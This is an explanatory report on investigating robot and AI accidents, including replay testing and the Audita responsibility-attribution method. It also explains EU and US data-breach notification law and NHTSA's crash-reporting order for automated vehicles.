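In the Florida crash, the car correctly registered that it was leaving the drivable area but neither warned the driver nor braked, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). Mary Cummings, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety who testified for the victims' side, did not know why.

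Some robots can explain their actions in words when asked. Salvini and colleagues caution that an explanation generated afterwards may not match the process that produced the action. They also worry that judges may trust it too much. An investigator can use the explanation as one more hypothesis to test.

### What replay can and cannot establish

To replay a decision, an investigator should first run the same model version on the recorded inputs without changing anything. If the model produces the recorded action again, the log probably contains everything that mattered to that decision. If it doesn't, an input, a setting or the correct version is missing.

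The investigator then changes one input at a time. In the Tallinn case, covering the lit billboard in the recorded images would test part of Starship's explanation. If the model then classified the light as red, the billboard contributed to the error. Recorded sound can be tested the same way. The Next Web's *How to investigate when a robot causes an accident* (2022) describes a care robot that does not respond to a call for help, perhaps because a loud fan drowned out the voice or because the software misunderstood the words. Replaying the recording with the fan noise filtered out could help distinguish these causes.

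Replay is much weaker for a sequence of decisions. If the changed image makes the robot stop at the kerb, the next recorded image, taken from the middle of the road, no longer shows what the robot would see. The investigator then needs a simulation, which may differ from the real street in the detail that mattered. Replay also cannot explain why training left the model sensitive to billboards. Answering that requires the training data, which the model's supplier usually holds.

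Even an unchanged replay may not give the same result twice. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, get exact repeats only by fixing the model, the software versions and the random numbers, and by running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. Running several together changes the order of the arithmetic, and the rounding differences can alter the output. For a model that another company hosts, they compare many replays with and without the suspected cause, and report the cause only if the harmful outcome becomes rarer by at least

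δ + 2 × √(ln(4 ÷ α) ÷ 2n)

where δ is the smallest reduction worth reporting, α the accepted chance of a false finding and n the number of replays of each kind. With 100 replays of each and α at 5 per cent, the second term alone is about 30 percentage points. Suppose the model misreads the light in 80 of 100 replays, and in 60 of 100 with the billboard covered. The rule would not report the billboard as a cause. An ordinary comparison of two proportions would treat the same result as strong evidence, so the rule protects against false accusations at the price of missing some real causes. With 1,000 replays of each, the term falls to about 9 points.

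### Dividing causes among several parties

Most accidents have more than one cause. *Robot Accident Investigation* recommends why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a chart of events and test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The chart includes things that should have happened but didn't.

Its worked example is a fictional version of the care-robot accident. Rose falls while reaching into a high cupboard, and the robot doesn't raise the alarm. She had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would have made no difference, because it sent its signal through the home's wireless hub and the robot's connection to the hub had failed. The cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors as well. The robot had detected the lost connection and asked for help aloud, but Rose probably didn't understand the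 problem.

The same test works for the home robot that dropped a tray of hot tea when a stop command cut the power to its hand. Suppose the investigators find the following.

| Party | What it did | Would the scald have happened otherwise? | Did it break a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Its model steered close to a child, setting off the stop | No | Depends on the clearance it had promised |
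| Hardware maker | Built a hand that opens without power | No | No, it had warned the integrator |
| Integrator | Made the stop cut power to the hand | No | Yes, it ignored the warning |
| Remote operator | Skipped a required camera check | Yes, the camera was working | Yes |
| Owner | Asked for hot tea, as the manual allows | No | No |

The owner helped to cause the scald but did nothing wrong. An investigator who asked only who had broken a rule might blame the remote operator, whose violation did not cause the scald. *Robot Accident Investigation* cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure that was largely outside their control.

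### Audita's method and results

Du and Chen automate this reasoning for groups of robots and AI systems that send one another commands. Each command carries its sender's signature, a reference to the messages that prompted it and the effect the sender intended. The software first discards commands whose effects never reached the accident. It then searches for the smallest sets of causes whose removal would have prevented the harm, and confirms each by replay. Finally, it checks each party's conduct against duties registered in advance. Each cause receives a degree of responsibility:

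responsibility = 1 ÷ (causes changed together + facts held fixed during the test)

In the tray example, changing any one of four parties' actions would have prevented the scald, so each of the four scores 1. Suppose a worn latch would have opened the hand even with the power on. Fixing only the latch or only the stop would not have prevented the scald, so a test that changes one factor at a time would identify neither as a cause. Preventing the scald would have required fixing both, so each scores ½. The scores need not add up to 1, so an insurer cannot use them directly to split a bill.

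Du and Chen compiled 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from US workplaces, to make their test cases realistic. They attribute 11 to a single wrong command, 11 to a missing safeguard, 7 to an unexpected start during maintenance, 6 to protections that were defeated or effects that were cut off, 6 to a mixture of failures and 1 to an instruction passed down a chain. No accident had two causes that were each sufficient on their own. The missing safeguards are a good reason for investigators to look for precautions that nobody took, as well as examining what the robot did.

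On simulated accidents, Audita assigned every degree of responsibility correctly. Language models used as judges had an average error of 0.30 to 0.34, measured as the total difference between the degrees they assigned and the correct ones. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the judges always blamed someone, even though they were told they could answer "none". In a separate test on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita cut the error from 0.589 to 0.159.

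Audita's perfect score shows only that the software applies its definition of responsibility properly, not that a court would agree with that definition, because Du and Chen used the same definition to calculate the correct answers. The judge in most of these tests, Qwen2.5-72B, is also well behind today's best models, and none of the tests used a physical robot. On 184 logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 41 per cent of the time, no better than the judges.

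Three other limits matter in a home. Audita cannot detect influence outside its record, such as a shouted instruction or a push. It covers only events that happen at a definite moment, so it would miss a shoulder that grows sore over weeks. Its verdicts also depend heavily on who writes the duties. Changing only the standard of conduct altered who was found culpable in 69.8 per cent of cases. The output should be used as Du and Chen intend, as evidence for human and legal judgement.

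### Correcting the causes and checking the correction

A correction should address the causes that would defeat several safeguards at once. In Rose's case, the first of six recommendations is to give the robot a backup connection, and the second is to send connection faults to a maintenance engineer instead of announcing them to her. Reminding her to wear the bracelet is fifth.

Replaying the incident with the new software is necessary, but the robot may pass only because it now handles that particular image, or because it now stops at every bright sign. The company should also run the new version on thousands of ordinary recordings and look for changed decisions.

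Ordinary trials are a poor test of a rare fault. If the fault in Tallinn appears once in 4,000 crossings, an uncorrected robot has a 97.5 per cent chance of completing 100 trial crossings without an error. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen would take about 12,000 crossings without an error. Recreating the conditions of the incident (darkness, the lit billboard and a red signal) tests the correction far more quickly.

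### Who should investigate

The maker can usually start investigating first because it has the model, the engineers and the data from other robots, and it can correct a whole fleet in days. Airlines and hospitals already investigate hundreds or thousands of smaller events a year themselves, often through safety teams separate from daily operations. But the maker has a stake in the findings, and Salvini and colleagues point out that its help becomes a problem when it is a party to the lawsuit. UK courts also presume that a computer was working properly, so an injured person may need to pay an expert to show otherwise.

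A regulator has no product to defend, and it can demand records, compare manufacturers and press for a recall. However, it often depends on what companies disclose. Cruise's first report to the US regulator, for example, left out that its driverless taxi had dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Staff may also say less if they fear a penalty. *Robot Accident Investigation*, a 2020 paper, doubted that England's care regulator or Britain's workplace-safety regulator had the expertise to investigate robots.

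An independent body modelled on aviation accident investigators looks for causes without assigning blame. Under aviation law, information from major accident investigations can be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue claims, which gives witnesses a reason to be frank. Such a body can also examine the regulator's rules and publish lessons for every manufacturer. However, its investigations take months or years, and an injured person still needs evidence for a claim. A fair compromise would protect the interviews and analysis but leave the robot's original logs available to a court.

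The case for an independent investigation is strongest after a death or serious injury, or when the parties dispute the cause. Makers can investigate smaller incidents themselves if outsiders check a sample of their work, and regulators can enforce the changes that either kind of investigation recommends. An independent investigation can still include the maker. *Robot Accident Investigation* proposes a team with an independent leader, independent experts in robotics and human-robot interaction, a manager from the place where the accident happened, and one of the maker's senior engineers. In 2020 it found no UK body responsible for assembling such a team for robots that work among people. As a fallback, it suggested labelling every robot with its make, model and manufacturer's contact details, so that people would at least know whom to call.

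## How data-breach notification law works

When a company loses control of personal data, the law already largely determines whom it must tell, how soon and in what detail. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets these rules. Article 33 covers notice to a public authority, and Article 34 covers notice to the people whose data are involved. Both duties depend on how much risk the breach creates for those people, and neither requires a minimum number of people to be affected.

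Most of the duties fall on the data controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the data controller's behalf. If a robot company collects clips from homes and pays a contractor to label them, the company is the data controller and the contractor is a processor.

### What counts as a breach

A personal data breach is a security failure, whether an accident or an attack, that destroys, loses or alters personal data or gives someone unauthorised access to them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) divide breaches into three types. In a confidentiality breach, someone sees or receives data without permission. In an integrity breach, someone alters data without permission or by accident. In an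 availability breach, data are destroyed or the people who need them lose access.

One event can be more than one type of breach. Ransomware that locks a company's files causes an availability breach, and if the attacker also read the files, there is a confidentiality breach too. Even a temporary loss of access can count as a breach. The EDPB contrasts a hospital that cannot open its patients' records, and may have to cancel operations, with a media company that cannot send its newsletter for a few hours. Both have had a breach, but only the hospital's is likely to put anyone at risk.

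### When the 72 hours begin

A data controller must notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of the breach. The EDPB interprets "aware" as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly whether a breach happened, and the 72 hours do not run during that time. In one EDPB example, a bank customer phones to say that someone else's statement has arrived in the post, and the bank confirms the mistake within 24 hours.

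A company can be aware of a breach without being certain that it caused harm. If it loses an unencrypted USB stick, it becomes aware of the breach when it realises that the stick is missing, even though it may never learn whether anyone read the data. If a company fails to act promptly on an alert and a breach did occur, the authority may treat this as a failure to notify.

A processor must tell the data controller about a breach without undue delay, and does not have to assess the risk first. Suppose a robot company's labelling contractor finds on Monday morning that a folder of kitchen videos was open to anyone with the link, and tells the company at 3 p.m. The company is then aware of the breach and has until Thursday afternoon to notify the authority, even if it does not yet know who watched the videos. The GDPR does not set a deadline in hours for the contractor to tell the company,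 so the company should put one in the contract.

### Who must be told at each level of risk

| Likely effect on people | Internal record | Notice to the authority | Notice to the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk unlikely | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Risk, but not high | Required | Within 72 hours, where feasible | Not required |
| High risk | Required | Within 72 hours, where feasible | Without undue delay |

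The company assesses both how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Context matters as much as the type of data. The EDPB points out that a list of customers who receive regular deliveries is fairly harmless, but a list of those who have paused deliveries while on holiday would help a burglar. The risk is greater if the data concern children or make people easy to identify. It may be much lower if the data went by mistake to a supplier that the company knows well and can trust to delete them. For harder cases, the EDPB has published 18 fictional scenarios, which lawyers writing on JD Supra called "(somewhat) helpful".

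The board advises companies to notify when in doubt. Companies face no penalty for reporting an event that turns out not to be a breach, but failing to report a breach can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The authority can fine the company separately for poor security.

Encryption often removes the duty to notify. If a company loses a well-encrypted laptop but still has the key and another copy of the data, a thief can't read the data and the company can still use it. The company may still have to notify if someone later steals the key or finds a flaw in the encryption. Some devices also encrypt their data only when switched off, not on standby.

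A company also need not notify individuals if it acted quickly enough to remove the high risk, for example by stopping an intruder before they could use the data. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the company must instead inform them in an equally effective way, such as a public announcement. The authority can overrule a company's decision not to notify individuals.

The company must document every breach, including those it does not report, recording the facts, the effects and its response. The EDPB also recommends documenting the reasons for any decision not to notify. These records let an authority check the company's judgement later, which matters because a company can avoid trouble and embarrassment by rating its own breach as low-risk.

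### What the notices contain

The notice to the authority must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, and name a contact. Where possible, it must also give the approximate number of people and records affected. A company that does not have all this within 72 hours can send what it knows and add the rest in phases. It can also report several similar breaches together if they happened within a short time.

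Individuals must receive much of the same information in plain language and, where appropriate, advice on protecting themselves, such as changing a password. The EDPB says this should be a separate message, not part of a newsletter, and that a press release or a post on the company's blog is not enough. Companies should also avoid any channel the attacker may control, such as the speakers of a hacked robot.

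A company established in the EU reports a cross-border breach to one lead authority. A robot maker with no EU establishment has to notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them.

### The EU's proposed 96-hour deadline

The 72-hour deadline still applies, but it may change. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a European Commission proposal to extend it to 96 hours, focus notification on higher-risk breaches and introduce a common reporting template. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that they support the longer deadline and want companies to notify the authority only if a high risk is likely.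 Each country would have a single national entry point for reports under different EU laws. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament can begin only after its members agree their own position.

The extra day would probably matter less than the new threshold. Lawyers at White & Case (2026) expect the extra day to make very little difference to most companies, since first reports will still be general, with details to follow. The higher threshold would remove the middle row of the table above, so authorities would no longer hear about breaches that create a risk but not a high one. They would depend more on companies' internal records to find serious breaches that a company had rated too low. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, nevertheless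 backed both changes in February 2026, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

### How US law differs

California was the first US state with a breach notification law, which has been in effect since 2003. By 2018 all fifty states had one (Kesari 2024, *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*). Separate federal rules cover health data, publicly traded companies and critical infrastructure.

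State laws typically define personal information by listing data types, usually a person's name together with another identifier, such as a driving licence, passport or credit card number. Under such a definition, a leaked video of a family in its kitchen might not require notice, whereas the GDPR covers any data about an identifiable person. States often update their laws, so a company has to check each state's current list.

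States also differ on what triggers the duty. In the working version of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti surveyed the laws as they stood in 2009 and counted at least 25 states where a company had to notify people once it was reasonable to assume that an unauthorised person had acquired their data. Others required notice only if harm was also reasonably likely. The law of the customer's home state applies, so an Oregon shop that loses a Californian's data must follow Californian law.

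Many states require notice "without unreasonable delay" instead of setting a deadline. Kesari reports that states with a deadline usually set it at 45, 60 or 90 days. The GDPR's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, but it applies only to notifying the authority. The GDPR sets no fixed number of days for notifying individuals.

### Whether the laws reduce identity theft

States passed breach-notification laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. They used victims' reports to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. The working version of the paper used 800 half-yearly observations from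 the 50 states and adjusted for factors such as income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. It estimated a reduction of 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8.

This design would give misleading results if states passed laws because identity theft was already rising there. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. Chance played a part in California, where a legislator who co-introduced the law later attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and an unrelated interest in digital signatures.

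The size of the effect is harder to accept. The percentage in the working version is the fall in all reported identity theft, including theft that began with a lost wallet. The published version attributes up to 35 per cent of known cases to corporate breaches. If the laws affected only those cases, breach-related theft would have had to fall by at least 16 per cent to reduce the total by 5.7 per cent. That is a large effect for a law that works mainly through notification letters, especially since Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

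Kesari used about twenty years of data to estimate the effect of each type of provision separately. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rates had followed a similar path before adoption, and measured how far the state's rate diverged from the mix afterward.

| Provision | Average change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
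| Notice also required if a thief takes encrypted data and the key | −11.5% |
| Company must tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for telling consumers | −9.3% |
| Company must tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The results suggest that telling an organisation with the expertise to respond can help more than telling consumers alone. But the effects varied widely between states, and estimated identity theft rose in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina after they gave consumers a right to sue. Kesari cannot determine why a provision worked, and a state that adds a duty to tell the regulator may be giving identity theft more attention in other ways. The increase in the last row might be partly due to people reporting more theft after receiving more notices, though Kesari found little evidence for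 this.

### How companies and customers respond

Notification laws are also meant to make companies improve their security, but the evidence that they do is conflicting. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systematic evidence that the laws reduced breaches. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, also compared states before and after adoption and found a significant reduction. Breaches are difficult to count because the laws lead companies to disclose some they would once have kept secret, so the recorded number can rise even while security improves.

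Fear of losing customers is one proposed reason for companies to improve their security. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers left Home Depot, a US home improvement chain, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from it. They compared sales over 20 weeks in 2014 at 188 shops that had a competing Lowe's within three miles and 114 that did not. Customers could easily switch only in the first group, but sales there did not fall relative to the second.

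The result is less conclusive than the title suggests. The margin of error on the main sales measure is wide enough to allow a relative fall of about 16 per cent. The estimate for visits is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5 per cent. The data cover only debit card payments through one bank, and the comparison would miss customers who stayed away from both groups of shops equally. Still, a mass departure of customers would probably have shown up.

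Many people who receive a notice do nothing. Romanosky and colleagues cite reports that fewer than 10 per cent of 163,000 consumers used the free credit monitoring offered after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, and that 44 per cent of identity theft victims ignored breach letters. These figures are nearly twenty years old and come from different kinds of survey, so they are a weak guide to what people would do today. They also concern letters that asked people to guard against possible future fraud, a task that is easy to put off.

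### Too many notices, too late and too vague

The legal scholar Fred Cate, whom Romanosky and colleagues quote, argued that notices do too little if breaches cause harm and are an unnecessary cost if they don't. People who receive many notices may also stop reading them. The GDPR sets a higher threshold for telling individuals than for telling the authority, which the EDPB says protects people from "notification fatigue". Kesari's estimate for laws without a low-risk exemption gives this approach some support. But this approach relies on the company to decide which breaches are low-risk.

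Shorter deadlines do little about breaches that nobody has noticed. Home Depot appeared to be unaware of its breach for several months, until the journalist Brian Krebs disclosed it on September 2, 2014, according to Hydari and colleagues. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have started only then. The GDPR partly addresses this by requiring companies to have measures that detect breaches promptly, so an authority can act against a company for detecting a breach late as well as for reporting it late.

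Vague notices are a problem in both systems. Romanosky and colleagues cite evidence that very few US letters said which data had been compromised or gave a contact for help. The GDPR requires both a contact and a description of the breach. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), adopted in June for public consultation, would give companies a common form for reports to authorities, making the reports easier to compare and omissions easier to spot. A company may still not have established all the facts by the third day, so the follow-up report matters at least as much as the first.

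### When a robot event is also a data breach

A robot incident is a data breach if security failed and personal data were affected. An injury does not meet this test by itself, and a robot can cause a serious breach without malfunctioning. The table applies the GDPR to some likely cases, although the details could change the answer.

| Event | Is it a data breach? | Probable notices |
|---|---|---|
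| A robot drops a tray on a visitor's foot | No | None under the GDPR |
| The company sends one family's clip to another family | Yes, confidentiality | The authority, and the family if the clip is intimate |
| A thief takes a robot holding a day of unencrypted video | Yes, confidentiality and availability | The authority and probably the household |
| A thief takes the same robot with its video encrypted and the key safe | Yes, availability | Probably none, since the robot would soon have overwritten the video |
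| A faulty update erases the only recording of an injury | Yes, availability | The authority, and the injured person if the loss could ruin a claim |
| A robot enters a bedroom and records a guest, and the clip stays in the company's secure system | Probably not | None under Articles 33 and 34, though the recording may break other GDPR rules |

The clips that companies collect to improve their robots are vulnerable to leaks. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that images from inside homes, including one of a woman on the toilet, had reached private social media groups. Development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 robot vacuum had taken them in 2020. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, which labels data for training AI, and contract workers in Venezuela had posted them. iRobot said that the robots were modified test models it never sold, and that their users had agreed in writing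 to share data.

The robots worked as their makers intended, and the images leaked during human review. In GDPR terms this was a confidentiality breach, because agreeing to let a company collect images does not authorise its contractors' workers to post them online. Where the GDPR applied, the labelling company would have had to tell iRobot without undue delay. An image of someone on the toilet would very probably have met the high-risk test, so iRobot would have had to tell both that person and the authority.

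A robot company may struggle to notify visitors affected by a breach, because it may have a guest's face but no name or address. The EDPB says that a company without the data to contact someone should inform them as soon as this becomes feasible, for example when they ask for a copy of their data. A guest who does not know that the robot was recording has little reason to ask. The company could ask the household to pass on a warning, but a message that describes the clip might reveal something private about the guest to the host.

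An attacker who takes over a robot through its internet connection may be able to watch through its camera and move its arm. If the arm hurts someone, the company has both a data breach and a physical incident. The 72-hour notice would cover the access to the camera, but a data-protection authority may have neither the power nor the expertise to order a repair to the arm. The EDPB reminds data controllers that other laws may require separate notices for the same event.

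## Reporting crashes of automated vehicles to authorities

Reporting duties are more developed for driverless cars than for any other robot that works among the public. In the United States, a company must report a serious crash to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, within five days, and NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. New UN rules, likely to take effect in early 2027, will require manufacturers in many other countries to report crashes and some problems that have not yet caused a crash.

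The US crash rules require much less judgement than data-breach law, under which companies must assess how much risk a breach creates before they know whom to tell. The duty to report a crash begins with a physical impact. This makes it easier to enforce, but a car can behave dangerously many times without causing an impact that must be reported.

### Which companies and vehicles the US order covers

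The US reporting duties come from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 under its power to demand information about vehicle safety. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs until April 2028.

NHTSA's crash reporting order binds only companies that the agency has named and formally served. These include vehicle makers, suppliers of driving software and companies that run driverless fleets. Private owners and drivers have no duties under it. If a crash involves several named companies, such as a carmaker and the developer of its software, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

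The order sets stricter duties for automated driving systems (ADS) than for "Level 2" driver assistance, because an ADS may have no attentive driver to correct its mistakes. An ADS performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, as in a Waymo taxi. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

The order also covers some delivery robots. It applies to vehicles made mainly for public roads, and the companies it names include Nuro and Refraction AI, which have both developed delivery robots that travel on the road. It much less clearly covers robots that spend most of their time on the pavement, such as Starship's in Tallinn, even though they have to cross roads.

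### Crash, engagement and notice

The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's own vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, if a driverless taxi swerves and a van hits a lamp post to avoid it, the taxi is involved because its steering contributed to the crash.

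The driving system must also have been "engaged" at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. Even a rejected attempt to switch it on counts. Without this window, a company could leave a crash unreported because the system handed control back to the driver just before the impact.

The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice", which means information from any source, including a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. If a passenger tells a taxi company on Monday that its car knocked a cyclist over, the company must report by Saturday, even if nobody there has watched the recording. Data-breach law, by contrast, allows a brief investigation before the deadline starts.

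NHTSA relies on allegations because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency rejected proposals for independent verification of reports, partly because checking them first would delay them. As a result, some first reports will be incomplete or wrong.

### Five days or the following month

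A company must report a crash on a publicly accessible US road within five calendar days of notice if any of the following happens:

- Someone dies.
- Someone goes to hospital for treatment.
- Any vehicle in the crash strikes a vulnerable road user.
- An air bag opens in any vehicle.
- Any vehicle needs towing away, if the crash involved a car with an ADS.

A vulnerable road user is anyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including pedestrians, people in wheelchairs and motorcyclists. The reporting duty doesn't depend on which vehicle the injured person was in or which vehicle's air bag opened.

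Companies report less serious crashes of ADS vehicles in a monthly list. A company must report a crash by the 15th of the month after it receives notice if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report the crash if its vehicle was the only one involved, or if its vehicle struck another vehicle or an object. If another car bumps a stationary driverless taxi and does $600 of damage, the taxi company does not have to report it. Crashes of vehicles with only driver assistance do not go on a monthly list.

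The monthly deadline gives companies about two to six weeks to report a crash. A company that learns of a scrape on March 1 has 45 days, and one that learns of it on March 31 has 15. If the 15th falls on a weekend, the monthly deadline moves to the next working day, but the five-day deadline does not move.

The table applies the order to three crashes, each with the system engaged.

| Crash | Car with an ADS | Car with Level 2 driver assistance |
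|---|---|---|
| The car brushes a cyclist, who gets a bruise | Within five days | Within five days |
| Two cars collide and one needs towing, but no air bag opens and nobody goes to hospital | Within five days | No report |
| The car scrapes a bollard and does $300 of damage | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

If the contact with the cyclist left no bruise or scratch, and nobody alleges otherwise, it was not a "crash" and neither company has to report it. A cyclist may also ride off and find a bruise that evening, without knowing which company ran the car.

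The tow-away would have been reportable for both cars under the previous version of the order. In 2025, NHTSA removed the tow-away requirement for driver assistance, introduced the $1,000 threshold, and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

### Updates, confidentiality and penalties

A first report may be incomplete. If the company later receives materially new information about certain items, such as the severity of an injury or whether the system was engaged, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month. According to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where NHTSA publishes the data, the company does not have to seek out that information. A company that does not follow up on an injury may therefore have nothing to update.

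NHTSA adds new reports to the public data every month. It removes personal details, gives the month of each crash but not the day, and withholds the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. Companies can claim confidentiality for the three items that would be most useful for working out why a car crashed: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. They must justify each claim and mark the exact words they want withheld from the written account.

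A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What the 2026 renewal would cost

US agencies need approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget before they collect information from the public. Without a valid approval, nobody has to provide the information. The office last approved the crash reports in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026 NHTSA requested another three years for the order in its current form. Most of the 14 comments it had received on the plan were supportive. AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle agencies, called the order the only mechanism of its kind now operating.

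NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that about 110 companies will send 9,574 reports a year.

| Type of report | Expected number a year |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance, within five days | 3,704 |
| ADS, within five days | 2,810 |
| ADS, monthly | 2,615 |
| Updates to five-day reports | 445 |

The agency estimates that each report takes two hours of work: one hour for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information systems manager. The total is 19,208 hours a year, compared with 31,319 under the previous version of the order. The labour would cost the companies about $2.4 million in total, or roughly $250 a report, which is very little for an industry of this size.

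The same procedure would take far more time if it covered small events in homes. The example company with 1,000 home robots has about 100 task runs a day that involve undesirable behaviour. At two hours each, reporting them all would take 73,000 hours a year, nearly four times NHTSA's estimate for all 110 vehicle companies. A reporting duty for home robots would need a threshold, a much shorter form or both.

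#### Why five days replaced one

Under the previous version, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and ten days to send an update. They complained that they had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, and that the short deadline made mistakes more likely. NHTSA found that its follow-up often began several days after a report arrived, so the extra speed achieved little. It also noted that most companies contact the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Waymo did so on the day its car struck the child in Santa Monica.

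The delay in NHTSA's follow-up is a good reason for the longer deadline, because a deadline shorter than the agency's response time mostly creates work. The companies' voluntary calls are a weaker reason, because a legal deadline matters mainly for companies that would rather keep quiet, and they now have four more days. NHTSA stopped at five days because a longer wait would increase the risk of losing evidence.

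### Objections from consumer and industry groups

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supports the renewal but wants companies to disclose more. It argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. In its January 2026 survey of 2,228 US adults, 89 per cent said companies should have to tell regulators about collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving vehicles.

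Its other objection is that a company can avoid "notice" by not collecting crash data. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when investigators contacted the company. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that programme to send crash data. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any manufacturer technically able to receive such data to find and report crashes.

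NHTSA kept its definition and pointed out that "notice" already covers information from any source, not just data sent by the car. But this does not help if nobody tells the company about the crash. News of a fatal crash will usually reach the manufacturer eventually, but news of a crash that only set off an air bag may never reach it.

Industry complains that the order is too burdensome. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association for carmakers and their suppliers, says NHTSA's estimate of the burden counts only the reports that companies file, although they must check every crash they hear about to see whether it is reportable. Between 2018 and 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under an older reporting scheme. If checking each one took 15 minutes, that would add 4,500 hours a year, or nearly a quarter of NHTSA's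 estimate. The association is probably right that the estimate is too low, but even twice the estimate would be a modest burden.

The association asked for several changes, and NHTSA declined them:

- **Drop driver assistance.** The association says the driver stays in control and that NHTSA has other sources of data. NHTSA replied that these reports had informed numerous investigations.
- **Exclude minor damage.** A small bump to a car full of sensors can easily cost more than $1,000, so the association wants a definition of "crash" that leaves such damage out. NHTSA kept a broad definition so that companies would not have to make subjective decisions about what counts.
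- **Count business days.** The association wants five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA replied that companies can report early to avoid a weekend deadline.
- **Shorten the 30-second window to five.** The association cites UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, which uses five seconds. NHTSA said that 30 seconds allows for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is driving. A change would also make it harder to compare new reports with older ones.

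NHTSA has the better argument about the window. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h returns control to its driver eight seconds before a crash. The car covers about 220 metres in that time, and the driver may spend much of those eight seconds working out what is happening. A five-second rule would exclude the crash from the data, even though the handover may have caused it.

The association has a stronger argument about procedure. It says that such a broad duty should come from a regulation, with full public consultation, and not from an order. One combination of steering assistance and adaptive cruise control was available in roughly half of new US vehicles by the 2025 model year, so the order will soon apply to most new cars. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation and says it will reconsider the 30-second window in the process.

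### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving because its members belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global technical regulation No. 26 lets each country decide what to put into its own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes it as almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations, though the text may still influence them.

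Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. It takes effect when the United Nations objection period ends, around January 30, 2027, unless too many countries object. It will not bind a country that has objected, and a country that agrees with it can choose to start applying it later.

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the adopted text is UN document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 with final corrections, some of which changed the data recording requirements. It covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, categories that were not designed for small robots travelling on the pavement at walking pace.

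#### Monitoring vehicles in service

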